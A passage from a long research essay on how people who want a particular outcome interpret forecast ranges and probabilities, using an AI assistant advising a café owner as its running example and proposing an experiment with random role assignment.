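People who lean towards one option early on tend to judge later information in its favour. *Predecisional Distortion of Risk Information Seen in Icon Arrays* (Strueder, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined whether icon arrays would prevent this in people choosing between two medical treatments. An icon array is a grid of small symbols in which the coloured ones represent, for example, the patients who die.

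In the first of three studies, participants distorted the risks shown in icon arrays about as much as other information about the treatments. The second study compared risks with and without the arrays. Participants judged a 6% risk of death to be worse, relative to a 3% risk, when it belonged to the treatment they liked less. The arrays did not significantly reduce this difference, and the pattern was the same in the third study.

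These participants saw exact risks, so they had no range to exploit, but their preferences still affected how serious those risks seemed. Similarly, the café owner might agree that four dots out of 20 represent a loss and consider that a small risk, while her partner is alarmed by it. They might disagree because she wants the café, or only because they value their savings differently.

### One number without a range

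Giving only the central estimate of 20,000 euros is the simplest way to stop the owner choosing 60,000, but it leaves out the risk of a loss, which her partner needs to know. If the 90% range is 10,000 to 30,000 euros, a loss is almost impossible. If it is -20,000 to 60,000, the chance of a loss is about 21%, and there is a 5% chance of losing more than 20,000, in which case the couple would lose their flat.

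The economist Charles Manski calls exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions "incredible certitude", and has criticised policy analysts for producing them. Such certitude can have serious consequences. A 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons, published to make the case for war. An official investigation later found no deliberate distortion, but it found that the public version had left out, or failed to make clear, warnings in the original intelligence about how limited the evidence was. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons of mass destruction.

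Adding a range to an estimate usually reduces trust only slightly, though forecasters may leave ranges out for fear of losing people's trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some were also told that the figure could be between 10% and 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the people who produced it. A second study, with 2,309 people, found similarly small effects for projections of future deaths.

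Vague warnings reduced trust more than numeric ranges did. People who read that the percentage was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower" trusted both the number and its source less. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments, explicit verbal warnings lowered trust in the numbers by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for ranges with a best guess. An assistant that replaced its range with "profits are hard to predict" would therefore probably lose more trust and give the owner less information.

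*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies showed no detectable effect.

Averages can hide opposite reactions, as they did in Kuhn's work on environmental risks. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) propose in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that admitting uncertainty reduces trust in a source more among people who already agree with the evidence. If so, an owner who hears a welcome forecast might resent the range around it. However, when van der Bles and colleagues used migration figures, people's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

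A range also helps the forecaster if things go badly. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010), people judged mock intelligence forecasts after learning what had happened. They tended to blame forecasters less, and to find them more credible, if the forecast had given a range of probabilities instead of a single probability. This gives honest forecasters a reason to use ranges, but a company also benefits if its assistant hedges more than the evidence requires.

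*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) cites a study in which people relied more on others' estimates, such as estimates of the calories in food, when these were given as narrow ranges than when they were given as wide ranges or single figures.

A source that conveys false certainty can also lose trust later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) gave some people a single figure for how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, and others a range with an explanation of why it was uncertain. According to Gretton and Mastroianni, trust in the government representative generally fell when later evidence showed the vaccine was less effective, but it fell less among people who had been told about the uncertainty at the start. Because those people received both the range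 and the explanation, we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. Batteux and colleagues also warn that ranges increase worry and reduce understanding, and suggest that a range alone is not enough.

### Advice for food-safety officials

The European Food Safety Authority has turned this kind of evidence into instructions for its staff. The manual, by Hart and colleagues, lists eight ways a scientific assessment can express uncertainty. The simplest is a plain conclusion with no mention of uncertainty. Others include a description of where the uncertainty comes from, a precise or approximate probability, and a full probability distribution. The manual gives separate advice for entry, informed and technical audiences. Communications staff write for the first two, and the scientists who made the assessment write for the third.

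Hart and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence, and some of their advice rests on judgement. They ask for research on whether different formats lead people to different decisions. That evidence is also missing in the café case.

*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* describes how communicators may have to give up simplicity to be open about uncertainty. One way to handle this conflict is to write for several audiences. An AI assistant could start with a short answer and give more detail on request. But an owner who would rather not know may never ask for it, so the short answer has to contain enough to prevent a serious misreading.

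### The café answer in three formats

The first rewritten answer adds a median and a probability: "You are as likely to make more than 20,000 euros as less, and there is a 90% chance that the result will be between -20,000 and 60,000." The second adds an inner range: "There is a 50% chance that it will be between about 3,600 and 36,400." The third is the 20-dot picture.

The next table shows which beliefs are consistent with each answer if the owner accepts the forecast and knows that the outcome is as likely to fall above each range as below it.

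| Answer | Possible chance of more than 30,000 euros | Possible chance of a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original bare range | Anything | Anything |
| Median and 90% range | 5% to 50% | 5% to 50% |
| Median, 50% range and 90% range | 25% to 50% | 5% to 25% |
| Picture with 20 dots | About 35% | About 20% |

If the owner signs only when her chances are better than even, the first rewritten answer is enough to stop her, and the others add nothing to that decision. If she would sign at 40%, she could use either of the first two answers to justify signing, and only the dots would rule it out.

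The inner range helps the partner more. With only the median and the 90% range, he could still insist that the café has an even chance of losing money. The inner range puts that chance at no more than 25%, because its lower end, 3,600 euros, is above zero.

The first answer is short enough for almost any conversation. The second has seven numbers, and a hurried reader might remember only the 60,000. The third needs a picture, or a sentence telling her the dot counts.

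## When does a decision threshold serve better than a range?

The café owner still has to work out what a median or a set of dots means for the lease. The assistant could do this for her by finding the profit at which her best choice changes and reporting the chance of passing it, called the threshold probability. She needs 30,000 euros, so her threshold probability is 34%, and the assistant could report it without mentioning the 60,000.

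Sometimes the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. Suppose she wanted to run a café for pleasure and would go ahead unless she stood to lose more than 40,000 euros. Every figure in the range, from -20,000 to 60,000, leads to the same choice, and under the bell-shaped forecast the chance of a loss above 40,000 is less than 1%. The assistant can then tell her that the uncertainty doesn't affect her decision.

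Uncertainty can make people delay for no good reason. Van der Bles and colleagues describe work by Tversky and Shafir in which students who didn't know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book a holiday than students who knew. The students who didn't know would even pay a little to postpone the decision. But a student who would book the holiday after either result gains nothing by waiting.

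### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters use a simple rule to decide how likely harm must be before protection is worth paying for. Let p be the probability of harm, C the cost of protection and L the loss that protection avoids. Someone who does nothing expects to lose p × L on average, while someone who pays for protection loses C. Protection is therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, which means when

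p > C / L.

Suppose it costs $1,000 to salt a road, and ice on an unsalted road would cause $6,000 of damage. Salting saves money on average if the chance of ice is above $1,000 / $6,000, or about 17%. If the chance is 10%, the expected damage is $600, so it's cheaper to leave the road unsalted. If the chance is 25%, the expected damage is $1,500, which is more than the cost of salting.

The cost-loss rule can give a different answer from a forecast of the most likely temperature. Odbert (2018), of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, compares two roads. One in Norfolk had a forecast minimum of 3°C and a 10% chance of freezing, while one in Herefordshire had a forecast minimum of 0.5°C and a 0% chance. Someone who saw only the temperatures would worry about Herefordshire. If the threshold for salting is a 17% chance of freezing, neither road needs salt. But if an accident in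 Norfolk would cost $20,000, the threshold there falls to 5% and that road should be salted.

Steele (2018), also of the Met Office, notes that real decisions are often more complex than yes or no, but considers the rule a sensible basis for using probabilities. The rule compares average costs over many nights, whereas the café owner will sign one lease. If losing the flat would be a disaster, the couple should count that loss as larger than the flat's price.

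### Working out the café decision

The owner is risking a loss for the sake of a gain, so she needs a slightly different version of the rule. She should sign if p × gain is greater than (1 - p) × loss, where p is now her chance of success. This means that

p > loss / (gain + loss).

If failure would hurt her as much as success would please her, she needs a better than even chance. If failure would hurt twice as much, she needs 67%. If it would hurt half as much, she needs 33%, and the assistant's forecast would be just high enough.

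Suppose she considers the two equally important. Before she sees any forecast, she tells the assistant that she needs 30,000 euros to live on and wants a better than even chance of making it. Her target is 10,000 euros above the assistant's central estimate, or 0.41 standard deviations (10,000 / 24,300). Under a normal curve, the chance of exceeding it is 34%. The assistant can answer, "You have about a one in three chance of making 30,000 euros. You wanted a better than even chance, so this forecast doesn't support signing."

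| 90% range (euros) | Chance of more than 30,000 | Chance of more than 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| -20,000 to 60,000 | 34% | 66% |
| 0 to 40,000 | 21% | 79% |

If she needs 30,000, she should refuse to sign under either range, and if she needs only 10,000, she should sign. Under the narrower range, her chance of making 30,000 falls to about one in five.

Suppose her partner sets a different threshold and would agree to the lease as long as the chance of losing more than 20,000 euros is below 10%. That chance is 5%, so the lease meets his threshold but not hers. The couple can now discuss what they need from the café instead of arguing about which end of the range to believe.

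### Tests with icy roads

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested whether such probabilities improve decisions. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes a computer game in which students managed a road maintenance company for 120 winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 of their virtual budget on salt, or spend nothing and risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. They could win a small cash prize for good results.

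In the first experiment, 304 students each saw one of four kinds of forecast. All four gave a single expected temperature. One gave nothing else, one added a recommendation on whether to salt, and two added the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. The researchers also made half of the forecasts less accurate. They measured the average cost to expect from each student's decisions, so that lucky weather didn't affect the results. The table shows the extra cost compared with the best possible decisions, for students who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

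| Added to the expected temperature | Extra daily cost, more accurate forecasts | Extra daily cost, less accurate forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $140 | $521 |
| A recommendation | $127 | $459 |
| Chance of freezing, as a percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Chance of freezing, in days out of 100 | $89 | $320 |

Students who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. Their advantage in dollars was larger when forecasts were less accurate. On those days the chance of freezing was never below 26%, so the best policy was to salt every time, but students who saw only a temperature often took the risk of not salting.

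One reason for caution is that the kind of forecast made no significant difference among students who started with the less accurate forecasts. Another is that when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, just above the point at which salting was worth its cost, students who saw percentages failed to salt on 65% of days, compared with 51% for students who saw only the temperature.

The students knew the chance of freezing but apparently not how high it had to be to justify paying for salt. Hardly any described a strategy that compared the cost of salting with the penalty. Those who reported a cut-off typically salted only once the chance reached about 30%. Because frost could cost the students money, some of their gambling may have been wishful thinking. LeClerc suggests instead that people tend to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss, and that the students underestimated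 the risk because they rarely saw a freeze.

Explaining the rule didn't help much. In a second experiment, with 169 students, some read how the computer had calculated its recommendations, including the 17% figure. Overall, their decisions were no better than those of students who saw only a temperature, although they made fewer mistakes when the chance of freezing was close to 17%. In a third experiment, with 178 students, those who saw both the recommendation and the chance of freezing had a lower average expected cost than those who saw only the temperature ($1,034 a day compared with $1,121). But *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) reports that they did no better than students who saw the chance of freezing without a recommendation.

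These comparisons were between a threshold probability and a single temperature, so they don't show that a threshold probability works better than a range. LeClerc cites an earlier study by Roulston and colleagues, in which people also made better decisions when they learned how likely the temperature was to fall within a certain distance of the forecast.

### Reading a threshold off a range

A much larger experiment shows how hard it can be to work out the probability of reaching a threshold from a range. In *The Met Office Weather Game*, Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2019) analysed decisions by 8,220 people who played an online game about an ice-cream seller. Some players saw the chance of rain as a percentage, but they had to judge the chance of reaching 20°C from a single temperature forecast or a range.

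Players' temperature estimates varied much more than their rain estimates, presumably because they had to work out the temperature probabilities themselves. The rain and temperature questions also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison of formats. Stephens and colleagues also cite a study by Tak and colleagues, in which 140 people used various charts to estimate the chance of passing a given temperature. Their estimates were systematically optimistic.

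Even a percentage can confuse people who lose track of what it refers to. About 15% of players seem to have given the chance of the opposite event, perhaps because they thought the question was about staying dry. An assistant should therefore say "a 34% chance of making at least 30,000 euros" rather than "34% for your target".

A range can also lead to different decisions depending on how much probability it is meant to cover. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) asked people to play an electricity operator who must shut off a circuit if high winds might start a fire. Participants saw a chart with a 50% range for wind speed and a danger line at 50 miles per hour. They earned 5 cents for a correct decision, paid 2 cents for each shut-off and lost 10 cents if the wind crossed the line while the power was on. If p is the chance of crossing, shutting off earned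 5p - 2 cents on average and leaving the power on earned 5(1 - p) - 10p cents. The two are equal when p is 35%.

Someone who shuts off the power whenever the 50% range crosses the line will act once the chance of crossing it exceeds 25%, which is reasonably close. With a 95% range for the same wind, they will act once the chance exceeds 2.5% and cause many needless power cuts. The chance itself is the same whichever range the forecaster draws. Fygenson and colleagues report that people in earlier studies did make more cautious decisions with 95% ranges than with 50% ranges.

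There is less evidence about AI systems. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain an AI's predictions were. But it did not test whether a threshold probability stops people with a stake from favouring the answer they want.

### Changing the target afterwards

The owner could still get the answer she wants by lowering her requirements. When she hears "34%", she may decide that she could live on 15,000 euros, which raises her chance to 58%. Or she may decide that one chance in three is enough. She can defend either choice, because nobody else knows exactly how much money she needs or how much risk she can stand.

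The best remedy is for the assistant to ask what profit she needs and how sure she wants to be, and repeat her answers, before it gives the estimate. She may still choose a low target because she hopes to sign, but she won't know how low it has to be for the forecast to meet it. If she later wants to change the target, the assistant can remind her of the original and ask what has changed, since a cheaper flat would be a good reason but disappointment with the forecast would not.

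Some evidence supports setting the threshold before seeing the forecast. In the experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgments were less biased only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether people read forecasts with less bias if they set a threshold first.

Organisations may also find it difficult to set a threshold. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* (Taylor, Dessai and Bruine de Bruin, 2015) reports a survey of 50 representatives of organisations interested in long-range forecasts. Most said their organisation liked information that made yes-or-no decisions easier, but relatively few said it had clear guidelines on how much statistical confidence it needed before acting.

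### Near misses and unknown needs

With a single threshold of 30,000 euros, a profit of 29,500 counts as a failure, just as a loss of 20,000 does. The owner might borrow the missing 500 euros from a friend, but not 50,000. Under the assistant's forecast, she has about an 8% chance of missing her target by less than 5,000 euros. If such a result would be tolerable, the assistant should say so, or add a second threshold for the outcome she fears. For example, it could tell her that she has a 34% chance of making at least 30,000 euros and a 21% chance of a loss.

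Ranges have this problem too, since people in the lava experiment by Teigen and colleagues treated the edge of a range as a sharp cut-off. Unlike the owner's living costs, the limits of a range are arbitrary.

The assistant may not know those living costs. It can ask, but people may not want to discuss their savings, and the salting experiments suggest that they aren't good at judging how much risk is worth taking. It would probably help to ask about consequences first, such as what she would do if the café made only 10,000 euros and how much she could afford to lose. If she prefers not to answer, the assistant can give the chances for several targets, so that she chooses the target but not the probability that goes with it.

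### Hope can affect a probability too

People with a stake in an outcome can also be too optimistic when they estimate a single probability. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared researchers' predictions for trials they ran with the actual results. On average, the researchers gave a 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 13% of the 536 trials did. They gave a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients, but only 43% of trials did. The researchers were making forecasts, not reading someone else's, so these results suggest that the café owner shouldn't simply supply the probability herself.

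Readers may also play down a probability that someone else has calculated. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision* cites a study in which pilots underestimated the danger of storms even when the system gave probabilities, and flew into areas they should have avoided. The owner might hear "one in three" and think of people who succeed against worse odds.

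This is harder if she has already chosen a required chance of 50%, because 34% is clearly less. She can still decide that the assistant has underestimated her café, but she has to roughly double the odds of success to get from 34% to 50%. With the narrower range, she starts from 21% and has to nearly quadruple them. The protection is therefore weakest when the threshold probability is close to the required chance, where a small, honest disagreement about the forecast could also change the decision.

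The probability may also rest on poor evidence. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* used a version of the salting task to study how people respond to statements of the forecaster's confidence. Fygenson and colleagues then confirmed that such statements can change decisions about wind forecasts. An assistant could add that its 34% comes from national averages and that it has no information about her street. That would be honest, but it might give her a reason to ignore the number. Neither study tested this with people who wanted a particular answer.

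Overconfident forecasts are a further problem for some thresholds. If the assistant's 90% ranges have only 75% coverage, as in the earlier example, the owner should still refuse. But the chance of losing more than 20,000 euros is then above 10%, so the partner's condition is no longer met. Weather forecasters can check such probabilities against thousands of past days. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* did this for GenCast, an AI weather model, including its forecasts of whether heat and wind would pass extreme values. But an assistant has far fewer comparable cafés to learn from.

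### Who should set the threshold?

An assistant that says "don't sign" has decided how much risk the owner should accept. An assistant can also influence her by choosing which target to mention. It could truthfully say that she has a 66% chance of making at least 10,000 euros, which sounds encouraging but doesn't answer her question. Taylor and colleagues warn that recommendations that make uncertainty less noticeable can give people a false sense of certainty and lead them to take risks they wouldn't otherwise accept.

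LeClerc tested what happens when a recommendation uses the wrong threshold. In another salting experiment, with 388 students, the penalty was $5,000, so salting was worthwhile from a 20% chance of freezing. Depending on the group, the computer recommended salt from 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Students who strictly followed the 40% version would have had an average expected cost of about $1,138 a day. They averaged $1,042, or $997 if they also saw the chance of freezing, so they evidently overruled some of the bad advice. But students given the correct 20% version overruled good advice too. They averaged $1,050, or $991 if they also saw the chance of freezing, when following every recommendation would have brought the average down to $920.

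This supports giving the probability even when the assistant also makes a recommendation. The user should choose the threshold, and the assistant should make clear that its advice depends on that choice. Flood managers, for example, often have to set their own thresholds to suit their needs and their organisation's goals when no official one exists, according to *High-resolution impact-based early warning system for riverine flooding*.

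People can understand probabilities and may find them more useful for decisions, according to a review of 25 years of research described in the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*. The salting results are broadly consistent with this, although the students' mistakes at 17% to 23% show that people can understand a probability without knowing when to act on it.

### Decisions that still need a range

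A threshold works best for a choice between two actions. If the owner has already signed the lease and is deciding how much cash to keep in reserve, she needs to know how large a loss could be, which a yes-or-no answer about making 30,000 euros wouldn't show. The lower end of the 90% range is a loss of 20,000 euros, so a reserve of that size would cover her losses in 95% of cases.

A prospective café owner also needs a range if she will use the forecast for several decisions, such as how many staff to hire and when to give up her job. A published forecast should give a range too, because its readers have different needs that the forecaster can't ask about. Someone only starting to think about a café may not have a threshold yet. If the assistant insists on one, she may invent a number and later treat it as a firm requirement.

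For the lease, the assistant could give the threshold answer first, then the range with its probability and central estimate. The owner would see the 60,000 euros again, but only after learning that her chance of making half that much is about one in three.

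## How can the effect be tested?

The hypothesis is that people with a stake lean towards the end that suits them when an assistant gives a bare range, and lean further when the range is wider or comes with less information about which values are likely. A real café owner and her partner know different things as well as wanting different answers, so researchers have to assign at random which answer each participant has a stake in.

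Mayraz (2011) assigned stakes in this way in a discussion paper also called *Wishful Thinking*. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict the price on a later day. About half played farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and the rest played bakers, who earned more if it was low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy. The farmers' predictions averaged £452 higher than the bakers' on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000, with a standard error of £123, and the gap was larger for charts that left students less certain.

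Mayraz found a larger gap among the more confident students, which is evidence that they weren't just typing the number they hoped for because they considered prices unpredictable. In that case, the least confident students should have shown the largest gap. The later replication attempt is a bigger worry, because it found apparent pessimism. Mayraz also assigned roles to whole sessions, and there were only 12, so a new experiment should assign each person separately.

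### Eight groups

The café version needs two roles and four formats, which makes eight groups. A computer draws the café's profit from one of two files of simulated results. Both files have a median of 20,000 euros and a bell-shaped distribution, but one is twice as spread out as the other.

| Format | What the assistant tells participants | File |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare wide range | "Between -20,000 and 60,000 euros" | Wide |
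| Bare narrow range | "Between 0 and 40,000 euros" | Narrow |
| Range with central estimate | "Between -20,000 and 60,000 euros, and as likely to be above 20,000 as below" | Wide |
| Threshold probability | "There is a 34% chance of more than 30,000 euros" | Wide |

An AI assistant receives the figures for each file and writes the answers. The researchers check the answers and show everyone in a group the same one, so the assistant can't adjust its answers to please individual participants. Participants know that the cafés are simulated, so they have little reason to hold opinions about them. Three of the formats describe the same file, so any difference between these formats in the gap between roles must come from the format.

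The stakes should probably be losses, because Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking about losses but not about gains. Everyone starts with £12. People in the owner's role lose £1 for every 10,000 euros the profit is below 80,000, and people in the partner's role lose £1 for every 10,000 euros it is above -40,000. A profit of 20,000 leaves both with £6, while a profit of 60,000 leaves the owner with £10 and the partner with £2. Final payments are limited to between £0 and £12.

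Each participant then goes through these steps:

1. The computer draws the profit and keeps it hidden. Engelmann and colleagues warn that people in such experiments may think their answers can influence the outcome, and an early draw gives them no reason to.
2. The participant makes a first estimate, before learning their role.
3. The computer assigns the role at random and explains the stakes.
4. The participant reads the assistant's answer, which stays on the screen.
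5. The participant reports what the assistant's answer means and what they themselves believe, in random order.
6. The participant makes a choice that depends on whether the profit will be above 30,000 euros.
7. The computer reveals the profit and pays for one part of the experiment, chosen at random.

Paying participants for only one part of the experiment prevents hedging. Mayraz paid for both the stake and accuracy, so a cautious farmer could predict a low price as insurance, because the accuracy bonus would offset some of the loss if the price did turn out low. In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 students admitted they had not always reported their best guess. The £452 gap excludes them, and including them reduces it to £390. In the café experiment, the computer could select the stake for payment half the time and the other tasks the rest of the time.

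### Chips, payments and a choice

For each report, the participant places 20 chips, each representing a 5% chance, in bins 10,000 euros wide from -60,000 to 100,000. Vivalt and Coville used a similar method with policymakers and note that researchers consider it a gold standard for measuring beliefs. Mayraz asked only for a prediction and a confidence level, which could not have shown whether someone thought both ends of a range were more likely than the middle.

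Participants place the chips once for the assistant's forecast and once for their own. Suppose an owner centres the chips on 20,000 euros for the assistant's forecast but on 35,000 for her own. She has understood the answer and disagrees with it, so a clearer format may not change her mind. If she centres both on 35,000, she has misread the answer, and adding a central estimate might help.

The payment for the assistant's chips depends on how closely they match the file. For the participant's own chips, the payment should follow a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives people the best expected reward when they report what they really believe. One such rule uses the share of chips in the bin where the profit falls, p, and the sum of the squared shares in all the bins, S. The participant's chance of winning a £10 prize is

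(1 + 2p - S) / 2.

Suppose someone thinks the profit has a 75% chance of falling in one bin and a 25% chance of falling in another. If she divides her chips 15 to 5, S is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Her chance of the prize is 94% if the more likely bin is right and 44% if the other is, or about 81% on average. If she puts all 20 chips in the more likely bin, she wins only if that bin is right, so her chance is 75%.

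Most participants won't work this out, and explaining it in detail may make them report less truthfully. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, cite evidence that this can happen with a similar rule. They told participants only that honest answers gave the best chance of a bonus, and offered the details at the end.

The choice is between a ticket that pays £10 if the café makes more than 30,000 euros and one that pays £10 if a coin lands heads. The coin ticket is the better choice with both files, because the café's chance of making that much is 34% in one and 21% in the other.

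The choice can't replace the chips, because people may bet on an outcome they want without thinking it likely. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009) describes the evidence for such wishful betting as strong and for wishful thinking as weak. In its two laboratory market experiments, wishful betting also distorted beliefs, because the bettors seemed to know more than they did. A partner in the café who sees the owner sign a lease might likewise conclude that the owner has good information.

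### Euros and half-widths

Researchers should report how far the stakes move people's guesses both in euros and in half-widths, the unit used for the lean. When ranges differ in width, the effect can grow by one measure and shrink by the other. In the next table, owners' best guesses average 4,000 euros more than partners' with the narrow range, and the table shows what three simple rules predict for the wide range.

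| If the effect of a stake is | Gap, narrow range | Gap, wide range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same number of euros | 4,000 euros (0.2 half-widths) | 4,000 euros (0.1 half-widths) |
| The same share of the range | 4,000 euros (0.2 half-widths) | 8,000 euros (0.2 half-widths) |
| Proportional to the variance | 4,000 euros (0.2 half-widths) | 16,000 euros (0.4 half-widths) |

If the effect is a fixed number of euros, a researcher who reports it only in half-widths will conclude that wide ranges reduce wishful reading. If it is a fixed share of the range, a researcher who reports it only in euros will conclude that the wide range doubles the bias, and one who reports it only in half-widths will conclude that width makes no difference. The effect in euros matters for the lease, and the effect in half-widths helps to distinguish between theories.

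Paying the same rate with both files helps the experiment distinguish Mayraz's formula from the fixed-share rule. At £1 per 10,000 euros, the ends of the wide range differ by £8 and the ends of the narrow range by £4. If researchers doubled the rate for the narrow range to make its difference £8 as well, Mayraz's formula would predict a gap of 8,000 euros with that range. That is 0.4 half-widths, the same as with the wide range, which is the pattern the fixed-share rule also predicts.

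### Estimating the gap

A participant's position is the same as their lean, except that it counts as positive towards high profits for both roles. The gap for a format is

gap = average position of owners - average position of partners.

If owners and partners lean equally far in opposite directions, the gap is twice the average lean. Suppose owners shown the bare wide range expect 24,000 euros on average and partners shown the same range expect 12,000. The gap is then 12,000 / 40,000, or 0.3. The average across both roles is 18,000, perhaps because people suspect chatbots are too optimistic, but that suspicion affects both roles and so doesn't change the gap.

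The effect of a format is the change in the gap. If a central estimate brings the two averages to 21,000 and 17,000 euros, the gap falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so the effect is 0.2.

This measure doesn't suit the threshold group, whose members never see a range and have to guess where most of the results lie. For that group, researchers should compare the probabilities that owners and partners assign to a profit above 30,000 euros. The chips show this probability in every group, because 30,000 is the boundary between two bins.

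### How many participants?

The necessary sample depends on how much guesses vary between people in the same group. If their positions have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is 20,000 euros with the wide range, the number needed in each role to detect a gap of 0.10 is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.10² = 392.

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. A gap of 0.10 equals 4,000 euros with the wide range. Mayraz's £452 is about 0.08 of half the price scale. If the true gap were 0.08, the experiment would need about 610 people in each role.

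A change in the gap is harder to detect because it depends on four averages instead of two. This doubles the variance, so detecting a change of 0.10 takes 784 people in each group, or 6,272 across all eight. If researchers compare the bare wide range with each of the other formats and correct for three comparisons, they need about 1,050 people per group.

Asking each person to judge several forecasts would reduce these numbers. If each participant judged six cafés and each person's answers had a correlation of 0.3, about 330 people per group would be enough instead of 784. However, participants who see several ranges may notice how wide each one is, so it would be safer to keep each participant to one format.

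Researchers also need to recruit extra people, because some won't pay attention. Thaler excluded about a quarter of the people who completed his experiment because they failed simple checks. In the café experiment, the checks should come before the computer assigns roles. Otherwise the stakes could affect who passes, and the remaining owners and partners might no longer be comparable.

### When people learn what they want

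Some participants could learn their role only after they had read the answer and it had disappeared from the screen. If owners and partners in this group differ as much as those who knew their role while reading, the stake affects what people report or how they think about the forecast afterwards, not how they read it.

Little and Nunnari used this method in their experiment on arguing about ballot proposals, and also asked participants for their opinion after each piece of information. Opinions started to diverge during the reading, and this accounted for about half of the extra effect of knowing one's side beforehand. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation. But it suggests that when an answer comes in parts, such as a list of scenarios, it would be useful to ask for an opinion after each part.

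The café participants should not have to argue a case. Mayraz discusses earlier experiments in which people played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did. But both sides had prepared to negotiate, so the difference may have arisen because they remembered the arguments they had looked for. Owners and partners who only read a forecast have less reason to search it for arguments that support their side.

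### Thaler's test of trust

Assigning roles at random addresses the objection that people's earlier beliefs explain how they read a range. Thaler's design also addresses it, and works for stakes that researchers can't assign, such as party loyalty. Participants read a message that the truth is higher or lower than their own median estimate, and judge whether it came from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong.

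In Thaler's model, a participant who sees a "higher" message judges the odds that the source is truthful as

prior odds × (chance of higher / chance of lower) × effect of the wish.

Using the participant's own median makes the two chances equal, so the middle term is 1. A difference in trust between "higher" and "lower" messages then suggests that the participant's wish is affecting their trust. This holds even for people who are slow to change their minds.

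The design depends on people reporting their true median, so Thaler paid them to do so. They lost one point for each unit between their guess and the answer. Raising the guess by one unit gains a point if the answer is higher and loses a point if it is lower, so the best guess is the one that the answer is equally likely to be above or below. Thaler obtained the upper quartile in a similar way, deducting three points per unit when the answer was above the participant's upper bound and one point per unit when it was below. The best upper bound then has a 25% chance of being too low.

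A researcher could add this test after the assistant's answer. For example, an owner might state a median of 25,000 euros and then read that the profit is "higher than 25,000". If owners trust such messages more than partners do, and the difference is larger after a wide range than after a narrow one, the result would support the hypothesis without assumptions about what participants believed beforehand.

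Ranges create a problem that Thaler's factual questions did not, because a range has an obvious middle. A participant in a hurry may state that middle, 20,000, as her median even though she thinks a higher profit is 60% likely. If she starts out thinking that the two sources are equally likely, she should then judge a "higher" message 60% likely to be true and a "lower" message 40% likely. This 20-point difference would look like wishful thinking but would come from sound reasoning, and it is more than twice the 9-point difference that Thaler found between welcome and unwelcome news. The experimenter should therefore calculate the median from the participant's chips and use it in the message.

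The test also measures trust in a message rather than how someone reads a range, so it works best alongside the chips. Researchers who want to adapt the test can start with the original analysis files in *Data and Code* (Thaler, 2024).

### A model of how people react to AI advice

Kovach and colleagues provide another way to separate wishes from earlier beliefs. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Participants then received an AI's answer, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could change their own. They left it unchanged 78.6% of the time.

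Participants who already agreed strongly with the AI hardly changed their estimates. Those who first put the chance that the person was over 21 at 10% or less, and then heard that the person probably was, raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8%. The pattern was much the same whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was.

In one model that fits these results, people look for the belief closest to their own that is consistent with the advice, then move part of the way towards it. "More likely Over 21" is consistent with any probability of at least 50%, so someone at 70% doesn't move. People whose beliefs were inconsistent with the advice moved about 56% of the way on average.

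Readers may treat a range in the same way, although Kovach and colleagues did not test this. An owner who expects 40,000 euros and a partner who expects to break even would both keep their estimates after hearing "between -20,000 and 60,000". With a range of 10,000 to 30,000, the owner would move to 34,400 and the partner to 5,600. The wide range would therefore preserve their disagreement even if neither wanted a particular answer. This is why participants in the café experiment give an estimate before they are assigned roles. The owners and partners should start with similar estimates, and the analysis can correct for any chance differences.

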